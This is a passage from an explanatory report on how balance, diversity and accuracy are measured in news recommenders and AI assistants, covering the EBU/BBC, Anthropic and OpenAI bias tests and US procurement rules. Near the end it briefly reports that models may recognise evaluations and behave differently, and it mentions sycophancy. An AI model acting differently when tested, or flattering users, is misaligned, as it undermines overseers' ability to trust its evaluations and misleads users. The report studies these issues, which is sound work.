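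Their metric first estimates each user's familiarity with a category, which is the share of its items the user has probably seen before they stop scrolling. Commonality is the product of these figures for all users:

Commonality = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₘ

If three users each have a familiarity of 0.5, commonality is 0.125. If their scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but commonality falls to 0.045. If one of them sees nothing from the category, commonality is 0. A recommender therefore can't make up for neglecting some users by showing enthusiasts more of the category.

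In tests with data on films, music and books, commonality captured something that existing measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not. Ferraro and colleagues concluded that recommender systems may need to include some suggestions that aren't personalised. Public broadcasters already provide these when editors choose the same programme for everyone's front page.

The metric assumes that everyone starts with the same knowledge and sees one list. It also makes large categories look neglected. If a category has 1,000 films, a user who sees ten of them has a familiarity of only 1%, even though ten films might be a good introduction to the category. Like the other metrics, it counts a recommendation the user scrolled past as if the user had learned something from it.

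### Media frames

Counting political parties doesn't measure how an article presents its subject. An article might present immigration as a matter of jobs, crime or fairness, and researchers call this angle a frame. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) labelled each article with one of 15 frames and gave a recommender an adjustable weight. Negative values favour frames unlike those the user has read, and positive values favour similar ones.

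The test used past clicks by 17,888 users of a Brazilian news service and 15,342 readers of Ekstra Bladet. Accuracy in the table is roughly the chance, in per cent, that the recommender ranks an article the user clicked above one they didn't. The frame columns show how much the frames in the recommended articles differ from those in the user's history, from 0 to 100.

| Weight | Brazil: accuracy | Brazil: frame difference | Denmark: accuracy | Denmark: frame difference |
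|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 66.8 | 78.5 | 56.3 | 65.5 |
| −0.4 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| 0 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| +1.0 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 65.9 |

In Brazil, a weight of −0.4 produced about 70% of the largest increase in frame difference and reduced accuracy by only 3 points instead of 11. The Danish results are less encouraging, because a strong preference for familiar frames also increased the difference, possibly because the Danish readers' histories covered nearly 12 of the 15 frames on average. A list that concentrates on a reader's favourite frame would differ from such a varied history, even though it is less diverse.

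The labels are also doubtful. The software chose the right frame for 67% of test articles in the American collection it was trained on, and for 53% of 300 Portuguese ones. It was especially poor at recognising "morality" and "quality of life", yet "morality" was its most common label for the Danish articles (33%) and "quality of life" for the Brazilian ones (28%). Today's large language models would probably do better than the small model used here, but people would still need to agree on which frame is the main one.

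Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use the same names for different things. *Democratizing News Recommenders (2025)* uses "alternative voices" for the difference between the recommended frames and the user's history. Dattawad and colleagues call that difference "calibration", and neither measure counts minorities.

### Scores from citizens

A broadcaster can ask people to judge public value instead of inferring it from an article's text. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses an app to poll thousands of viewers a day about programmes they have watched. The broadcaster in *Diversity of What?* asked viewers whether a programme included certain population groups or several perspectives, and its recommender balanced the resulting "public value score" against personal relevance. Swedish Radio instead has its journalists label stories that serve its public service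 goals.

NPO hears only from people who chose to watch a programme. To avoid this, Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, propose a nationally representative survey in Australia. They would collect a month of articles from the commercial site News.com.au, group them by headline features, and sample from each group. Respondents would rate articles for personal interest and for public interest, and a model would then estimate scores for unrated articles. They had not yet run the survey when the paper was published, so the paper includes no results, and it doesn't give a sample size.

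Asking separately about personal and public interest is useful because people may think a story matters to society without wanting to read it. The estimates for unrated articles are likely to be the weakest part, because they would rely on features such as how often people look up the names in a headline on Wikipedia and how emotional or surprising the wording is. A dull headline about pension rules could get a low score for public value even if the rules affect millions of people.

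Another question is whose judgement should count. If 90% of respondents see no public value in news for a small minority, an average score will hide the value that the other 10% see in it. Meese and Herbertson want to keep separate scores for people with different civic priorities, which would prevent this, but a broadcaster would then have to decide how to combine the scores.

### Does exposure change anyone?

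All of these metrics measure what people are shown or how they rate it. The four models concern the effects on people, who are supposed to become better informed, more tolerant or more willing to act. Meese and Herbertson cite an experiment by Mattis and colleagues that varied activation and alternative voices. It found limited effects, and participants had little interest in the most extreme versions of the critical model. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) warn that maximising an arbitrary measure of diversity could even fragment and polarise the news.

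One outlet's recommender also controls only part of what people read. The average British adult uses seven news outlets, according to a figure cited in Vrijenhoek's thesis. A balanced list may add little for someone who already reads both sides elsewhere, and a narrow list may do less harm than its diversity score suggests.

Researchers lack the data to settle this. The thesis examines four widely used public datasets and finds that all come from commercial outlets, cover short periods and miss the weeks around national elections. Public broadcasters could help by running their own experiments. A broadcaster could, for example, give 2,000 randomly chosen users a deliberative selection of news for three months, give another 2,000 its usual selection, and then ask everyone to state the main argument on each side of a current dispute. If 45% of the first group could do so, compared with 40%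 of the second, a test of that size would probably detect the difference.

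## Tests of balance and accuracy in AI assistants

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new answer to each question instead of choosing from articles that editors have already checked. Like a list of recommended articles, the answer can be one-sided, but it can also be wrong or credit a broadcaster with something it never reported. In 2025 public broadcasters, AI companies and the US government each set out criteria for judging such answers, and they defined balance differently.

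### How broadcasters graded four assistants

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They used 30 questions based on what people had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?". In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the assistants these questions and told them to use the broadcaster's journalism where possible.

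271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, the line between opinion and fact, context, and editorialising, which means adding a slant that the cited source doesn't contain. A problem was "significant" if it had a material effect, for example if an error could mislead the reader.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some kind of problem in 81%. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with a significant problem:

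| Assistant | Any | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context | Opinion and fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 6% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 6% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest serious factual errors. Its poor result came mostly from sourcing, and an answer with no direct link to a source counted as a significant sourcing problem. The full title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives the figure as 45% of the time, which overstates the finding because an answer without a link may still be accurate. Among answers that cited a participating broadcaster, 15% seriously distorted its reporting, which is a better measure of misrepresentation.

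Such distortions can make a broadcaster look partial. The Flemish broadcaster VRT quoted an economist who said the AI revolution would not have happened without the chipmaker Nvidia, and Gemini presented this opinion as VRT's own. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical radio sketch as if it were reporting.

The share of answers with significant problems varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, as did 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The first two questions are partly matters of opinion, so the journalists may also have disagreed more about what made a good answer.

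The broadcasters were grading products that use their work and compete for their audience. Their report also called for more control over how assistants use their content, and for regulators to consider making that content more prominent. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one over another, but not from being harsh on AI in general. Project teams checked that there was evidence for every significant problem, which should have removed unfair criticisms. However, the account of the method doesn't mention two journalists grading the same answer independently, as the Cardiff researchers did with part of their BBC sample.

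The study also did not compare the assistants with human reporters. The broadcasters could have mixed in unlabelled answers of the same length written by their own reporters. If the graders had found significant problems in 20% of those answers, the assistants' 45% would look less alarming than if they had found them in 1%.

The test conditions could have biased the results either way. Many broadcasters normally block assistants from reading their websites, and they lifted the blocks for the test, so answers in ordinary use may be worse. But asking an assistant to use one broadcaster's work may have caused some of the sourcing failures.

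The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's default model before the study came out. Checking one answer thoroughly could take a journalist several hours, and the EBU and BBC acknowledged that to repeat the test regularly, they would need a method that relies less on human reviewers.

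### Anthropic's paired requests

Companies that release new models every few months use AI to grade the responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 mostly American political topics and nine types of task. The requests in each pair take opposite sides. For example, one might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for one in favour of the Republicans'. Other tasks include writing funny stories and finding research that supports a position.

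The grader, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. Only the third verdict counts as even-handed. According to Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and creative writing on originality and quality. It separately records refusals and how far each answer acknowledges opposing views. The refusal count matters because a model that refused to write either essay could otherwise look perfectly fair.

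| Model | Company | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

Llama 4 refused most often, in 9% of cases, compared with 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers.

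Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the instructions a company gives its assistant before a conversation starts, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic had found that these instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a model is, so the comparison was not quite equal, and GPT-5's 89% may not reflect what ChatGPT's users experienced.

Like RADio's scores, this score doesn't show the direction of any bias. Sonnet 4.5 failed about 81 of the 1,350 pairs. It would score 94% whether all of those failures favoured the Democrats or half favoured each party, although only the first case would show a political slant. The grader already records which answer was better, so Anthropic could publish the direction too.

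A perfect score might not be desirable. If most research on a topic supports one side, a model that finds equally impressive evidence for both creates false balance. Anthropic's grader considers accuracy when it compares explanations and analysis, but its final verdict rewards similarity.

### OpenAI's slanted questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Of the questions about the Mexican border, for example, the neutral one is about its effects on security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one calls migration an invasion and suggests using the military.

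OpenAI uses its GPT-5 thinking model to grade the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The model checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side when several legitimate views exist, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0. Models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

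OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. But most conversations are about other subjects, such as recipes, homework or computer code. If 1% of answers concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political answers showed signs of bias.

These scores and Anthropic's describe models from 2025, which both companies have since replaced.

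### What each company treats as neutral

Three invented assistants show how the tests differ:

| Assistant's habit | Anthropic's even-handedness score | OpenAI's bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly with whichever side the user takes | Good, because both sides get similar help | Bad, because it amplifies the user's slant |
| Tells everyone that the issue is complex and stops there | Possibly good, so the refusal count has to catch it | Bad, because it avoids the question |
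| Argues for either side on request, but otherwise presents several views | Good | Good |

Anthropic's main score is higher when an assistant treats users with opposing views equally. OpenAI's score is higher when the substance of an answer stays the same however the user words the question. The first assistant in the table would be a poor source of news, since every user would become more convinced of what they already thought. Anthropic's count of opposing views would give some warning of this, but Anthropic doesn't combine it with the main score.

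The broadcasters treated an answer as balanced if it attributed opinions and gave enough context for a non-expert. They also checked the answer against its sources. OpenAI left web searches out of its test, although sourcing was the broadcasters' most common complaint.

### Do the graders agree with people?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 graded even-handedness the same way for 92% of a sample of 250 pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time, so Anthropic concluded that the models were more consistent than people.

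The 92% agreement scores only 0.55 out of 1 when corrected for chance, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 82% of the time. Chance agreement was this high because most pairs were even-handed.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5, unlike Claude, sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded neutral but didn't do what the user wanted. Using GPT-5 as a second grader is a useful check on whether Claude favours itself, and Claude's placing two rivals slightly ahead of Anthropic's own models is further evidence against such favouritism. But two models trained on similar text could miss the same political biases. Anthropic also doesn't report whether conservative and liberal graders agreed.

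Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors had about 10,000 Americans rate answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that respondents overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger slant.

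The hostile media effect can't easily explain this result, because it would lead Democrats to see a slant against their own side. But users were judging how an answer sounded, and an accurate answer can sound slanted when the evidence favours one party's position. Hall and colleagues found that a small change to the instructions made many models seem more neutral and gained users' trust. A company that adjusted its models until nobody complained might also remove true statements that one side dislikes.

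Anthropic could easily test the graders more directly by having 100 conservatives and 100 liberals judge the same 250 pairs, then publishing how often each group agreed with Claude. If Claude agreed with the liberals 90% of the time and with the conservatives 75%, its scores would depend partly on whose idea of fairness it had learned.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

In July 2025, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) barred US federal agencies from buying large language models, the technology behind AI assistants, unless the models follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be non-partisan and forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements, unless the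 user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If someone asks why white Americans are on average wealthier than black Americans, a fair summary of the research would include discrimination among the possible causes. Officials could disagree about whether that answer is truth-seeking or dogma.

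Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, left the reference to DEI out of the second principle. This guidance from the White House budget office tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, which often covers its training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
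- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies can also request more, including system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. The guidance gives pairs of politically oriented prompts as an example of such a test. Anthropic had published its paired test a month earlier, while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. The guidance sets no pass mark, so each agency must decide whether a score of, for example, 66% is neutral enough.

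The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research and advocacy group, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Government Executive (2025) pointed out that the government buys so much that its terms could influence the whole industry. Lawfare, a legal publication, objected that the policy let vendors evaluate themselves and gave existing contracts a "free pass". The "free pass" criticism is slightly overstated, because the guidance tells agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

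Vendors had a more practical complaint about a standard contract clause proposed in 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. A group of contractors said that companies that only resell or host someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The GSA changed the clause in the autumn. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the new version drops the ban on partisan judgements and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model give accurate and objective answers. But the government can run its own automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. This discretion could allow the kind of selective enforcement that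 critics of the FCC feared.

Other agencies apply the principles in their own way. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter about the guidance. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October the Pentagon told its buyers they must comply with the White House directives but could adapt the contract language to each purchase. A company could therefore sell the same model to two agencies under different definitions of neutrality.

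### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Alignment means making an AI system behave as people want, which is difficult when people want different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways a model could reflect that disagreement. Suppose a user asks whether the voting age should be 16 in a country where 55% of people oppose letting 16-year-olds vote, 30% support it and 15% are undecided.

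| Form | What the model does | Answer about the voting age |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable views | Gives the main arguments for and against, and explains why some people are undecided |
| Steerable | Adopts a view that the user chooses | Makes the case as a conservative or a youth worker would, if the user asks for that |
| Distributional | Varies its answers in the same proportions as a population's views | Over 100 separate conversations, answers "no" 55 times, "yes" 30 times and "undecided" 15 times |

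The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society treats as acceptable. It resembles a broadcaster's internal pluralism and leads to the same argument about which views are reasonable enough to include. For example, people may disagree about whether the answer should mention the proposal to let parents vote on behalf of small children.

Steerability gives users more freedom and makes it easier for them to avoid disagreement. Anthropic's paired requests mostly test steerability, since a model has to argue equally well for either side. OpenAI's check for one-sided coverage comes closer to testing the Overton form.

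Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer about as often as people in a population do, is useful for simulating an opinion poll but poorly suited to giving advice. Each user would get a single opinion without knowing that the next person might get another. A model that always gave the most likely answer would be worse in another way, because it would give every user the same opinion even if only 55% of people held it. Sorensen and colleagues found some evidence that the usual training to make models helpful and safe moves their answers further from the distribution of human opinion.

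An assistant can combine the first two forms by summarising the debate unless the user asks for one side. In either case it should get the facts right. A user who wants the case against votes at 16 still needs correct figures on youth turnout in Austria, where 16-year-olds have had the vote since 2007.

### Private answers and recognisable tests

When Arcom judged CNews, its staff watched programmes that anyone in France could have seen. An assistant's users don't all see the same output, because it writes each answer for one person and may answer the same question differently an hour later. A user can save a bad answer and complain, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it was typical. OpenAI based its estimate on real conversations, and outsiders can't repeat it without access to them.

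Researchers have to write their own questions, and small differences in wording can affect the result. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists excessive sensitivity to wording as a type of error, which includes sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic's test covers only one request and one reply, so it would miss a slant that develops over a long conversation. Volunteers could donate their conversations to researchers, though people willing to share them may not be typical users.

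Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell records of tests from records of real use, although people were better at it. A pair of opposed political essay requests is probably easy to recognise as a test. Anthropic has published its requests so that others can repeat its test, but this also lets developers train models on them.

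Testers could compare a model's score on the published pairs with its score on new pairs of requests that imitate ordinary users' messages. If the model treated both sides equally in 95% of the published pairs but only 80% of the new ones, the 80% figure would be a better guide to what users get.

Secret tests are harder to prepare for, but vendors and the public can't check whether the tests are fair. The law firm Jenner & Block noted that under the GSA's June draft, the government could test models without warning and had to reveal its benchmarks only if it penalised a contractor for bias. An independent tester could instead keep its questions secret for a year, then publish them with the models' answers and write new questions.
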